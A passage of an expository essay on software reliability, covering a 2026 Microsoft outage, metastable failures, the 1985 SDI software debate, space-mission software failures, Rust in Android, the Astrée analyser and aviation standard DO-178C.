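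Engineers restarted servers, but waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them again. Their usual tools for undoing a recent change didn't help because the faulty change was months old. They had to write an update that restored the earlier Windows code. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, then brought the servers back in batches. The outage officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*).

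*Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that the failure also spread to systems outside Microsoft, blocking chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel, where 15 guests were injured.

### What Microsoft could have known

Much of the relevant information was available before the outage:

| Condition | What Microsoft could have known | Why it raised no alarm |
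|---|---|---|
| The July fix | Its code, and that the test machines had fewer cores than many live servers | It passed the load tests and ran for three months |
| Teams traffic | That the system could move it to the Exchange gateway | Such moves were routine |
| Missing capacity | That nearly 14% was out of service | The loss had no effect on its own |
| Peak traffic | That it would come during American business hours | It came every working day |

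An engineer who had noticed all of this on the morning of 12 November would still have had little reason to act. According to Microsoft, the reduced capacity, extra Teams traffic and daily peak would normally have been within safe limits even in combination. Nobody knew that the July fix had lowered the load the larger servers could handle.

Microsoft could not have tested every combination of conditions, just as testers can't try every input or thread order. But testing its newest servers under heavy load from any source would probably have exposed the defect, so Microsoft didn't need to foresee this particular combination.

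Microsoft could read all the code and measure the servers, yet its explanation changed as engineers investigated. According to statements collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026), the company first said increased traffic was not the cause, then blamed an earlier network upgrade. Two days after the outage ended, it named the July fix and included increased load among the causes. Tsai also quotes a commentator who thought too many of the engineers who understood these systems had left the company. That might have slowed the diagnosis, but the commentator offered no direct evidence that it did.

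### How a failure can sustain itself

A metastable failure continues after the event that started it has ended. A trigger, such as a brief loss of capacity, pushes the system into a bad state, and a feedback loop keeps it there (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, 2021).

Retries are a common source of such loops. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second and users send 80. If an answer takes longer than a second, the user's program abandons the request and resends it, up to two more times. The server has no way to identify abandoned requests, so it processes every request in the order it arrives. Normally it answers within a second, so there are no retries and a fifth of its capacity is spare.

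Now suppose the server stops for three seconds and then returns to full speed:

| Second | Server | New requests | Retries | Requests finished | Requests waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stopped | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 2 | Stopped | 80 | 80 | 0 | 240 |
| 3 | Stopped | 80 | 160 | 0 | 480 |
| 4 | Working | 80 | 160 | 100 | 620 |
| 5 | Working | 80 | 160 | 100 | 760 |

By the fourth second the server is working normally again, but it needs nearly five seconds to get through the queue, so every answer arrives after the user's program has timed out. The program sends each new request three times, so 240 requests arrive every second and the queue grows by 140 a second, even though the server is working at full capacity. A minute after the server resumes work, 8,880 requests are waiting, although users are making no more new requests than before the stoppage.

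Restarting the server empties the queue, but it quickly fills again. In the next second, 240 requests arrive and the server finishes 100, so the 140 left over already mean a wait of more than a second. To recover, engineers have to break the loop. They could turn off retries, so that the 80 new requests each second fit within the capacity of 100. They could also block users until fewer than 33 new requests arrive each second, since the server could then handle three attempts at each.

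The loop depends on both retries and wasted work. If the server could discard abandoned requests without using any capacity, it could give users 100 useful answers a second when they wanted only 80, and it would soon recover.

Bronson and colleagues call a system vulnerable if it is working well but a trigger could push it into a lasting failure. In the example, the server is vulnerable whenever it receives more than about 33 new requests a second. Staying below that rate would mean leaving two-thirds of its capacity unused. Many companies accept the risk because that much unused capacity is expensive. Bronson and colleagues also argue that engineers tend to blame the trigger when the feedback loop is the real cause. If the loop remains, a different trigger can start it again.

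*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching public incident reports. Retries helped sustain more than half of them. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over about a decade were metastable. Some triggers add load and others remove capacity, and the Microsoft outage had both kinds.

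That outage looks metastable, because it continued through the American night, long after the peak that had set it off. But it may instead have continued because the servers couldn't carry even normal traffic, since business hours had begun in Asia by then and the defect was still in place. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, as saying that returning servers were "immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic". This is the same type of loop as in the retry example.

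### Two outages in 2025

AWS rents computing services to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, programs lost the ability to find DynamoDB, its database service, in the Northern Virginia region. The company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* explains that automatic programs called Enactors keep the service's list of network addresses up to date. There are several of them, so that the work can continue if one fails. Two of them, here called A and B, interfered with each other:

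1. Enactor A checked that its new list was more recent than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. Enactor B installed a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. Enactor A, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the newer list with its own.
4. Enactor B deleted that list because it was so old, which left DynamoDB with no addresses at all.

As in the SQLite race, one program acted on something it had read before another program changed it.

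Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines, remained impaired. The program that manages EC2's physical servers had lost contact with many of them while DynamoDB was unavailable. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS called this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program. EC2 did not fully recover until more than 11 hours after DynamoDB's addresses were restored.

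Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, failed on 18 November 2025. Its report, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which were added to a file used to detect automated visitors. The file usually had about 60 entries, and the program that read it had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, which caused an error the program could not handle, and it crashed.

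The system rebuilt the file every five minutes. Only part of the database had the new permissions, so for a while some files were good and others were bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, and Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack. They eventually stopped the faulty files and installed an earlier one, and most traffic was flowing normally about three hours after the failures began.

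### Would simple tests have prevented these failures?

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) reaches a more hopeful conclusion than these accounts, which make such outages look like rare coincidences that no tester could have anticipated. The study examined 198 randomly chosen, user-reported failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. It counted 48 of them as catastrophic because they affected all or most users.

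In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected an error that should not have been fatal and then handled it badly. Yuan and colleagues divided the 48 cases as follows:

| Cause of the catastrophic failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Trivial mistake in the code that handles an error | 35% |
| Other mistake that would show up if a test ran that code | 23% |
| More complex mistake in handling an error | 34% |
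| Something else | 8% |

In some of the trivial mistakes, the error-handling code was empty, contained only a note to finish it later, or shut down the whole system over a minor problem. The top two rows together make up 58% of the failures, all of which simple tests of error handling could have caught. Yuan and colleagues also wrote a tool that looks for a few of these error-handling mistakes. In nine systems, it found 143 bugs and bad practices that developers confirmed or fixed.

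Of the 198 failures, 77% required more than one event. But testers could reproduce 98% of all the failures with three machines or fewer, so they would not have needed a copy of a huge live system.

With only 48 cases, chance alone could move the 58% figure by about 14 percentage points either way. The sample also consists of bug reports about individual products, so it may miss failures that arise when a company connects several products or loads them in an unusual way. Tests often look simple only after somebody knows which error to simulate.

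Cloudflare's crash fits the pattern well, because a test with an oversized file would have exposed it. AWS's failure fits less well, because each Enactor would have passed a test on its own, and testers would have had to delay one at the right moment to expose the problem. Microsoft's defect was not a mistake in error handling, but the responses to it made the failure worse, as rerouting spread the overload and the regional barriers failed.

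### Interaction as the hazard

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that careful testing has a limit. *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, describes "system accidents", in which several failures interact in ways nobody expected. Perrow thought these were inevitable in systems that combine complex interaction, where parts affect each other in ways operators can't easily see or understand, with tight coupling, where trouble in one part quickly reaches the next and leaves little time to step in. He did not think such accidents were common, but he warned that extra safety devices can make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail.

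Microsoft's automatic rerouting is a good example of a safety device that spread a failure, but an incomplete one, because rerouting also prevents outages and hardly anyone hears about the ones it prevents. Perrow's theory has a related weakness. Investigators can find interactions that look complex after almost any accident, so the theory is hard to test unless somebody rates the systems beforehand.

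In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson treats safety as a property of the whole system and points out that an accident can happen even when every part meets its specification. One of her examples, from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, is a computer that controlled a reactor. Its designers had programmed it to sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong. One day, it had just added a catalyst and was only beginning to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a warning that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the flow low, as programmed. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the air.

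The code that handled the warning met its specification, so a test that only ran it would have passed. To find the problem, a tester would have needed to consider what the reactor might be doing when the warning arrived. This is a gap in Yuan and colleagues' remedy, which works best when the failure is obvious, such as a crash.

Still, their figures are good evidence against the view that complexity makes most of these failures unavoidable. People could have prevented more than half of the catastrophes in their sample without deeply understanding the whole system. Leveson also thinks Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can limit how parts affect one another as well as add spare parts. For example, a gateway could refuse rerouted traffic above a tested level. Some users would then lose service, but the overload would be less likely to spread to every server.

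### Did hurried patching cause the outages of November 2026?

Several other organisations had outages within days of Microsoft's. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that a router problem at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. For half an hour, United Airlines lost several applications that its pilots use, and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also went down.

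Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, ruled out cyberattacks. According to Deutscher, Clayton said authorities believed the disruptions came from companies patching far more vulnerabilities than before, as AI systems found thousands of them. Prince Kohli, who runs a software-testing company, said firms felt pressure to install fixes quickly, often without fully understanding how they would affect connected systems. The explanation is plausible, and the Microsoft defect did arrive in a fix, but Kohli's company benefits if customers worry about untested patches.

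The known details of the individual outages don't strongly support it. Microsoft's fix passed its load tests and then ran for more than three months. More time on the same test machines would probably not have exposed the defect, although a less hurried team might have tested on other machines. Microsoft also said the outage had nothing to do with AI. The FAA's trouble began with a router, and ABC News reported that officials blamed old technology. The NSA did not give a cause.

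Outages can increase because companies install more patches, even if engineers are no more careless or rushed than before. If one patch in 10,000 causes an outage, installing 100,000 patches instead of 50,000 raises the expected number of outages from five to ten. To show that haste was to blame, investigators would need to find that a larger share of patches had caused outages.

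## Software that had to work on its first real use

Microsoft, AWS and Cloudflare had time to diagnose their outages, repair the software and restart it. Other programs have to work on their first real use, in conditions that engineers can only simulate beforehand. Computer scientists argued in 1985 about whether anyone could trust such a program, and several space missions have since tested such programs in practice.

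### The missile-defence dispute

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to use a network of satellites, sensors and weapons to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. According to Reginald Adams in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, the software had to handle thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys in about 30 minutes. A government study estimated that this would take 10 million lines of code.

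Parnas resigned from SDI's computing panel in June 1985 and explained why in eight short essays. He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and said he did not object to weapons research in general. His case against SDI rested on four premises:

1. **The enemy's behaviour is unknown.** Programmers have to build in assumptions about the targets, such as how a warhead differs from a decoy. An attacker can change those features on the day of battle.
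2. **Nobody can test the system realistically.** Even minor changes to aircraft software need ground tests and then flights that closely imitate combat, and bugs still appear in battle.
3. **There is no time for repairs.** Military software becomes reliable partly through fixes in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. SDI's war would last 30 to 90 minutes.
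4. **There is no precedent.** Nobody had ever installed a large software system without extensive testing in realistic conditions, and nobody had experience of building anything similar.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident the system would work. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a teaching guide to the dispute, explains that Parnas meant everyday confidence, such as a driver has that the car will start. Parnas also said his argument did not depend on the program's size.

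He didn't think the system could make up for its defects by tolerating failures, either. SDI met none of the conditions that, in his experience, software needed to cope with broken parts: failures that were predictable, rare and independent, spare capacity, and deadlines it could miss without lasting harm.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought the critics were presenting a political objection as a technical one. He drafted several replies in July 1985, filed as *Computing for SDI*, in which he wrote that "no law of computer science" rules out verifying even the most complex programs, or making them reliable without wartime tests.

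McCarthy's main example was AT&T's software for switching telephone calls electronically. In a letter dated 31 July, McCarthy (1985) wrote that the software had 50 million lines of code and 14,000 interconnections, compared with an estimated 4,500 interconnections for SDI, and had worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on. He added that engineers could simulate battles more demanding than a real attack and use computers to check proofs that parts of the program were correct.

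The figure of 50 million is uncertain, since one of McCarthy's own drafts put the AT&T program at about 10 million instructions. The bigger problem is that a telephone network can fail without much harm. In the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985), an email forum, Barry Shein passed on a Bell engineer's stories of large failures that hardly anyone noticed. A caller who was cut off redialled, unaware that 25,000 other calls had dropped too. These stories are second-hand, but a study of failures in the US telephone network by Kuhn (1997) found that human intervention was one key to its reliability. SDI would have left people little time to intervene. Telephone engineers also had years of experience with the network before software began to run it, so they knew what the programs had to do.

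McCarthy and Parnas also disagreed about what would count as success. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally, so the shield had to be good enough for the United States to stop relying on nuclear weapons. McCarthy thought partial protection was worth having and wrote, "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." At a debate at Stanford that December, Parnas argued that an untrusted shield would do harm. The United States would keep its missiles because it couldn't rely on the shield, while the Soviet Union would have to plan as if the shield worked.

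McCarthy was fairly cautious in public. In the email digest *RISKS-1.10* (Shore, McCarthy and Moore, 1985), he wrote that if the physics allowed a good missile defence, people could write and verify the programs, but that doing so would be "quite difficult".

### Testing a shield in pieces

Other supporters hoped that a better design would make the software testable. Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist who stayed on the panel, agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms of the original plan. At the Stanford debate, he proposed space platforms that would operate without central control, each with its own sensors, weapons and computers. Different companies would write the programs. Engineers could then test each platform separately. Parnas replied that the platforms would still form a system. Warheads were so hard to tell from decoys, he argued, that the platforms would have to share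 sensor data, which would let them affect one another.

Lipton's proposal also needed the platforms to fail independently. If each of 100 platforms has a 30% chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, about 70 will work. But the Soviet Union might find a way to hide missiles from many platforms at once. In the same issue of *RISKS*, Martin Moore supposed that a trick that fooled one platform had a 70% chance of fooling each of the others. He calculated a 51% chance that at least 30 of the 100 would respond correctly, and less than a 2% chance that at least 40 would. Testing each platform separately would not reveal the danger unless the testers had thought of the trick.

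McCarthy was right that no theorem limits how large a reliable program can be. This is compatible with Parnas's conclusion, which was about confidence, because a program can be correct without anybody having good reason to trust it. McCarthy's methods don't solve that problem, because a simulated battle covers only the tactics its designers think of, and a proof needs a specification, which Parnas said nobody could write reliably for SDI.

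However, Henry Spencer (1991) pointed out in *Predicting system reliability* that people already rely on many systems that nobody has tested in the worst conditions. A general rule against trusting such systems would therefore go too far. Nobody tests an airliner in the most violent turbulence imaginable or a building in the worst wind of the century, and no Shuttle crew had tried the emergency return to the launch site. The forces meant to deter nuclear war had never operated under nuclear attack either. Spencer argued that engineers always extrapolate from milder tests, and that they should ask which tests allow them to do so with confidence. The continuity that Parnas described makes this extrapolation easier for a building.

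Nobody built the space-based shield, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, so the dispute was never settled in practice. Space missions are the nearest comparison, because their software also has to work in places where engineers cannot fully test it.

### The Space Shuttle's first launch attempt

NASA called off the Space Shuttle's first launch on 10 April 1981 because of a timing defect. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) is an insider's account from NASA's spacecraft software division. The Shuttle had five identical computers. Four ran the same main program, so that the others could outvote one that broke down. The fifth ran a backup program written by a different company, in case a defect disabled all four.

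The backup kept up with events by listening while the main computers fetched data from sensors and other equipment. If it heard a fetch at an unexpected time, it stopped listening to that group of equipment, so that a faulty main program couldn't mislead it. About 20 minutes before the planned launch, the crew and technicians tried to start the backup, and it would not synchronise with the others. The cause went back years:

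1. The first main computer to start has to choose a starting time for its repeating tasks, so it needs to know the current time.
2. Separate clocks might differ slightly and make the computers disagree. They therefore read the time of the next task in a queue, which is identical on all of them. The first computer's queue should be empty, in which case it uses its clock.
3. About two years before the flight, programmers made the computer run a shared routine before this calculation. The routine included a delay, which put an entry in the queue. The computer then took the time of that entry, slightly in the future, as the current time.
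4. A year later, programmers lengthened the delay a little to prevent an overload elsewhere. From then on, in about one start out of 67, the chosen starting time seemed to be in the past, and the computer postponed nearly all its tasks by one cycle.
5. A few tasks didn't use the calculation and ran on time. To the backup they seemed one cycle early, so it stopped listening to two of the four main groups of equipment.

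Most simulations began from a saved state, which skipped the faulty step. Testers would have needed about 200 fresh starts to have a 95% chance of triggering the defect. To notice it, they would also have needed an accurate model of the telemetry system, or both programs running together. The defect apparently showed up in a laboratory about four months before the flight, but when a fault doesn't recur, testers can easily blame their equipment.

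By the afternoon of 10 April, engineers understood most of the problem. Restarting the main computers that night cleared it, and the engineers knew the correct timing would last through the flight. The Shuttle took off on 12 April. An IBM analyst worked out the role of the queue about eight hours later.

Garman maintains that the defect did not threaten the flight. The main program had run perfectly for almost 30 hours, and the problem arose when it interacted with the backup, a safety device. NASA could wait until engineers had dealt with it. When Danny Cohen, the chair of SDI's computing panel, cited the Shuttle as a precedent in a debate at MIT, Parnas replied that NASA could delay a launch but the president could not ask the Soviet Union to delay a war.

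### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the loss to software from its predecessor, Ariane 4. Ariane 5 carried two units that measured its motion, one active and one in reserve, both running the same program.

Part of this program aligned the unit before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, the extra running time let staff resume an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which took at least 45 minutes. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but engineers kept it, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked.

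The alignment code converted a number that depended on horizontal speed to a 16-digit binary format, in which the largest possible value is 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. Unlike Java's silent overflow, this one raised an error, and the unit shut down its processor as specified. The reserve unit had done the same less than a tenth of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered so sharply that the air tore off its boosters, which triggered its self-destruct system.

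The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, and because they thought these values had physical limits or a large safety margin. But the inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked these values against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the units' specification.

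A ground test with simulated flight signals would have revealed the defect. The project originally decided to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it chose to use software models instead. Lions accepts that the reasons were technically valid but criticises the assumption that separate tests and earlier use on Ariane 4 had shown the units to be suitable.

The shutdown rule made the error fatal. It suited random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once, but both units had the same defect and received similar data, so both shut down. Lions suggests that the units could have kept sending their best estimates, and recommends treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct.

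### Mars Pathfinder

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed successfully in July 1997, but its computer then began to restart unexpectedly. Glenn Reeves, who led the software team, described the cause in an email, *What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997). The computer ran many tasks, and a higher-priority task could interrupt a lower-priority one. One high-priority task had to finish distributing data from the spacecraft's instruments eight times a second.

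Sometimes the low-priority weather task held a lock that the urgent data task needed. Medium-priority tasks could interrupt the weather task before it released the lock. The data task then had to wait for the medium-priority tasks as well as the weather task, a problem known as priority inversion. If the data task missed its deadline, another task detected this and restarted the computer. Pathfinder kept the data it had already collected but lost the rest of that day's planned activities.

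The Pathfinder defect appeared only when weather measurements coincided with a heavy load. Engineers had tested what they considered the best case for incoming data, but conditions on Mars were better. They had seen the fault before landing, but couldn't repeat it and had more urgent work on the landing software. Reeves defends the decision to put that work first on the grounds that the engineers had designed Pathfinder to recover from restarts, even several during its descent through the atmosphere.

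After the failures on Mars, the team ran the same activities on Earth with detailed logging. The fault appeared within 18 hours, and the logs made the cause obvious. The team fixed it by turning on an option that temporarily gives a task holding a lock the priority of any more urgent task waiting for that lock. The setting affected other locks too, so the team tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

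### Curiosity

The NASA rover Curiosity landed on Mars on 5 August 2012 with more software than all previous Mars missions combined. Radio signals took about 14 minutes to reach Earth, so engineers could not intervene during the landing. A parachute slowed the spacecraft, and a rocket-powered descent stage then guided the rover to the surface and flew away.

The team ran four automatic tools on the code every night, and the tools' reports overlapped surprisingly little. Across 145 reviews, developers considered about 10,000 comments from colleagues and 30,000 from tools, and 84% led to changes. The team also left checks for conditions that should never occur switched on in flight. If a check failed, it would normally put the spacecraft into a safe state so that engineers could investigate.

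With 120 tasks running in parallel, race conditions were a serious risk. For some critical parts, the team used a model checker, a program that searches the possible orders of events for one that breaks a stated rule. It found several subtle defects before launch. Engineers modeled one data-management component, which had about 45,000 lines of code, in about 1,600 lines. The checker could examine that model thoroughly, but its results held for the real component only if the model left out nothing important.

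Curiosity also had a second computer ready to take over during the landing. Running the same program on both would have given little protection against a defect in it, as Ariane 5 had shown, so the team wrote a simpler landing program for the second computer, which never had to take over.

### What separated the outcomes?

| First use | What engineers tested | What differed in reality | Chance to repair |
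|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle, 1981 | Flight software, mostly from saved states | A fresh start with unlucky timing | Yes, by delaying the launch |
| Ariane 5, 1996 | The units separately, and the whole flight with models of them | Higher horizontal speed than on Ariane 4 | None in flight |
| Pathfinder, 1997 | Data rates up to the expected best case | Higher data rates and more scientific work | Yes, after a restart |
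| Curiosity landing, 2012 | Code, models of critical parts and simulations | Nothing that stopped the landing | None during the landing |

Engineers understood the physics of all four missions well, but that helped only if they used what they knew. Ariane 5's speed was predictable from its planned trajectory, yet nobody applied that trajectory to the code that failed. SDI's designers would have known how missiles fly, but they could not have calculated which tricks an enemy would choose.

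Simulations also have to include the part that might fail. Ariane's simulations replaced the faulty units with models, and most Shuttle simulations skipped the start-up calculation. Running the same simulations more times would have left out the same parts. More faithful simulations were possible in both cases, but a simulation of a nuclear attack would always have depended on guesses about the attacker.

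Pathfinder's makers had seen a defect and not fixed it, but the mission succeeded because a restart delayed its work by only part of a day. On Ariane 5, an unnecessary calculation could shut down both navigation units, and the rocket could not survive without them. Engineers could not repair Curiosity's software during its landing, but the software only had to control one spacecraft through a planned sequence lasting minutes. SDI would have had to coordinate many weapons against an opponent, under a load that nobody could predict, with no chance to postpone or try again.

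This comparison supports Parnas's doubts about SDI more than it supports a general rule that software can't work the first time. But four famous missions are not a representative sample. People remember Ariane 5 because it exploded and Curiosity because its landing looked risky, while many uneventful first flights get little attention. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases or tell how much Curiosity's extra checks contributed. Curiosity might have landed safely without some of them, as Pathfinder did with a known defect.

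## Safer languages and strict development processes

Engineers read, test and replay software to find existing defects. They can also use languages and tools that rule out whole classes of defect, or control how people write software so that they make fewer mistakes and catch more of them before release.

### How Rust rejects a memory error

A language is memory-safe if its programs cannot read or write memory they should not touch. C is not memory-safe, as Heartbleed showed. Another common memory error is use-after-free, in which a program frees a piece of memory and then keeps using it. By then the memory may hold something else, and an attacker who controls the new contents can sometimes take over the program. C compilers generally accept such code.

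The Rust language has rules about who owns each piece of memory, and its compiler enforces them. This short program breaks one:

```
let name = String::from("Ada");
let r = &name;
drop(name);
println!("{}", r);
```

1. The first line stores the text "Ada" and makes `name` its owner. Every value in Rust has exactly one owner.
2. The second line makes `r` a reference to the text. Rust calls this borrowing, and `name` is still the owner.
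3. The third line hands the text over to `drop`, which frees its memory.
4. The fourth line tries to print the text through `r`, which now points to freed memory.

The compiler detects that the fourth line still uses `r`, so `name` has to keep the text until then. The third line gives the text away too early, so the compiler reports an error and produces no program. If the programmer swaps the last two lines, the code compiles. This check needs no test input, and nobody has to suspect a problem.

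The drawback is that the compiler also rejects some harmless programs. Suppose a program frees the text only when a setting is on, and prints it only when the setting is off. The program never does both, but the compiler rejects it anyway because it does not compare the two conditions, so the programmer has to rearrange the code.

Rust often can't determine before a program runs whether a position lies inside a list, so it checks during the run and stops the program if the position is wrong. Java does the same, as the binary search crash showed. A crash can still be serious, as when a Cloudflare program written in Rust failed in November 2025.

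### Memory errors in Android

Google has been adding Rust to Android, mostly for new code, while leaving much of the old C and C++ in place. By Google's count, memory errors accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory vulnerabilities also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share didn't fall just because other vulnerabilities became more common.

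Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

A single find gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate were 0.95 per million lines, five million lines would contain 4.7 on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be only 5%. Even that rate is about a thousand times lower than the rate for C and C++.

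The comparison has other weaknesses:

- People have had much longer to search the older code. If Google has found only a tenth of the memory vulnerabilities in its Rust code, the true density is 2 per million lines, which is still 500 times lower.
- The two languages may do different jobs. Some of the C and C++ code may handle riskier data or attract more attackers.
- Android's overall share also depends on other changes, such as better defences and more code in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe too.

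The difference in age also strengthens the case for Rust. Google has found that code tends to have fewer vulnerabilities per line as it gets older, so if the languages were equally safe, new Rust code should have more per line than old C++. The exact ratio is uncertain, but these problems could hardly explain a difference of this size.

Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler can't check. Programmers have to mark this code `unsafe`, and it makes up about 4% of Android's Rust. If those 200,000 lines were as risky as C, they would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities. The one vulnerability that Google found was in `unsafe` code in a program that decodes images. Android's memory manager had put guard areas around the data, so the error caused a crash that helped engineers identify it.

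Developers may also make fewer mistakes of other kinds in Rust. Vander Stoep reports that they had to withdraw medium and large changes about a quarter as often in Rust as in C++. Still, more than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory errors, and Rust's ownership rules do not prevent mistakes such as giving an app access to the wrong person's photos.

### Astrée and false alarms

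Engineers can also apply strict checks to C programs using static analysers, which examine a program without running it. Many static analysers look for suspicious patterns and miss some defects. Patrick Cousot and colleagues at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris designed Astrée to catch every defect of certain kinds, including division by zero, overflow, and reading past the end of an array.

Astrée does this by over-approximation. It calculates a set of values that each variable might have, and the set always includes every value that can really occur. It may also include some that can't. Suppose a sensor reading `x` is between 0 and 10, and a program contains these lines:

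```
y = x;
z = x - y;
result = 100 / (z + 5);
```

`z` is always 0, so the result is always 20. A simple analyser that tracks only ranges has `x` and `y` both between 0 and 10, and calculates that `z` is between −10 and 10. That range includes −5, which would make the program divide by zero, so the analyser raises a false alarm. A better analyser also tracks that `x` and `y` are equal, so it raises no alarm.

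If an analyser of this type raises no alarm, the error cannot happen on any input within the assumed ranges. In November 2003, Astrée raised no alarms on the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, which had 132,000 lines of C. An early version had produced about 1,200 false alarms on such code. Cousot's team eliminated them by adding ways to track relationships between variables, including special rules for the formulas that smooth sensor readings. This mattered because engineers have to examine every alarm, and after dismissing a thousand false ones they may dismiss a real one.

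The Airbus program was also unusually easy to analyse because it repeated one loop on a fixed schedule and never allocated extra memory while running. Most programs are less regular, so an analyser will either raise more false alarms or miss some defects.

Astrée's result also depends on the input ranges that engineers supply. If the Ariane 5 engineers had given an analyser the speeds of Ariane 4, it would have found no overflow. A program with no run-time errors can also still steer the aircraft incorrectly.

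### The Space Shuttle group

The Space Shuttle's main flight program became the best-known example of reliability through process. The group responsible for it, in Houston, belonged first to IBM and later to other contractors. When it found a fault, it did more than repair it. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) lists four steps:

1. Remove the fault.
2. Identify its root cause.
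3. Correct the weakness in the process that let the fault get past earlier checks.
4. Search the rest of the program for similar faults.

*They Write the Right Stuff*, a 1996 magazine article by Fishman, describes a rounding error in a version of the Shuttle software for crew training. The error made the robot arm stop moving at a certain point. The group searched for the same type of calculation elsewhere and found eight. Seven were harmless, but the eighth pointed the main antenna and could have cut contact with the ground at a critical time.

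The group kept records of every change and error going back almost 20 years. It also wrote detailed specifications for changes. The specification for a satellite navigation update that affected 6,366 lines of code ran to 2,500 pages. Separate teams wrote and tested the code, and each tried to find the errors first.

Fishman reports 17 errors in the last 11 versions of the program, which had about 420,000 lines. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) counted 16 errors in released versions since 1981 that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. Eight of those had been in software that flew, but none took effect in flight. Twelve less serious errors did take effect in flight, and three of them threatened the mission. United Space Alliance (2001), the contractor that later maintained the program, reported that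 no error discovered in flight had kept a mission from meeting an objective.

This was expensive. Fishman reports that the group had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, or about $83 a year for every line of code. The National Research Council put the cost of the whole process of developing and checking Shuttle flight software at about $100 million a year.

The program had more errors than these counts suggest. In the retrospective *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, Orr (2015), an engineer who worked on the program, says it still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors in January 1986, when Challenger was lost for reasons unrelated to software.

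Orr also describes a case where the four steps failed. In September 1981 astronauts in a simulator were practising an emergency landing in Spain when all four main computers froze. A routine that takes several cycles had started again before its first run was complete, and a leftover value sent the computers into unrelated code. The group drew up questions about all routines of this type, such as what happens if data changes halfway through, and used them to check the program.

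That check should have exposed another defect, which could have left the steering jets without fuel during an emergency. The reviewers apparently looked at the right variable but explained the danger away because the requirements were confusing. The process included the right check, but it still depended on the reviewers' judgment. Orr lists 24 flights that carried the defect before engineers found it in March 1986.

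### What DO-178C requires

Aviation authorities apply this kind of control across their whole industry through DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. It sorts software by how much harm a failure could do, from Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to Level A, where it could be catastrophic. Developers must meet more objectives at higher levels. They must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and measure how much of the code those tests run.

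Level A has the strictest rule, modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose an aircraft should raise its spoilers, the panels that help it slow down after landing, if it is on the ground and at least one of two wheels is turning:

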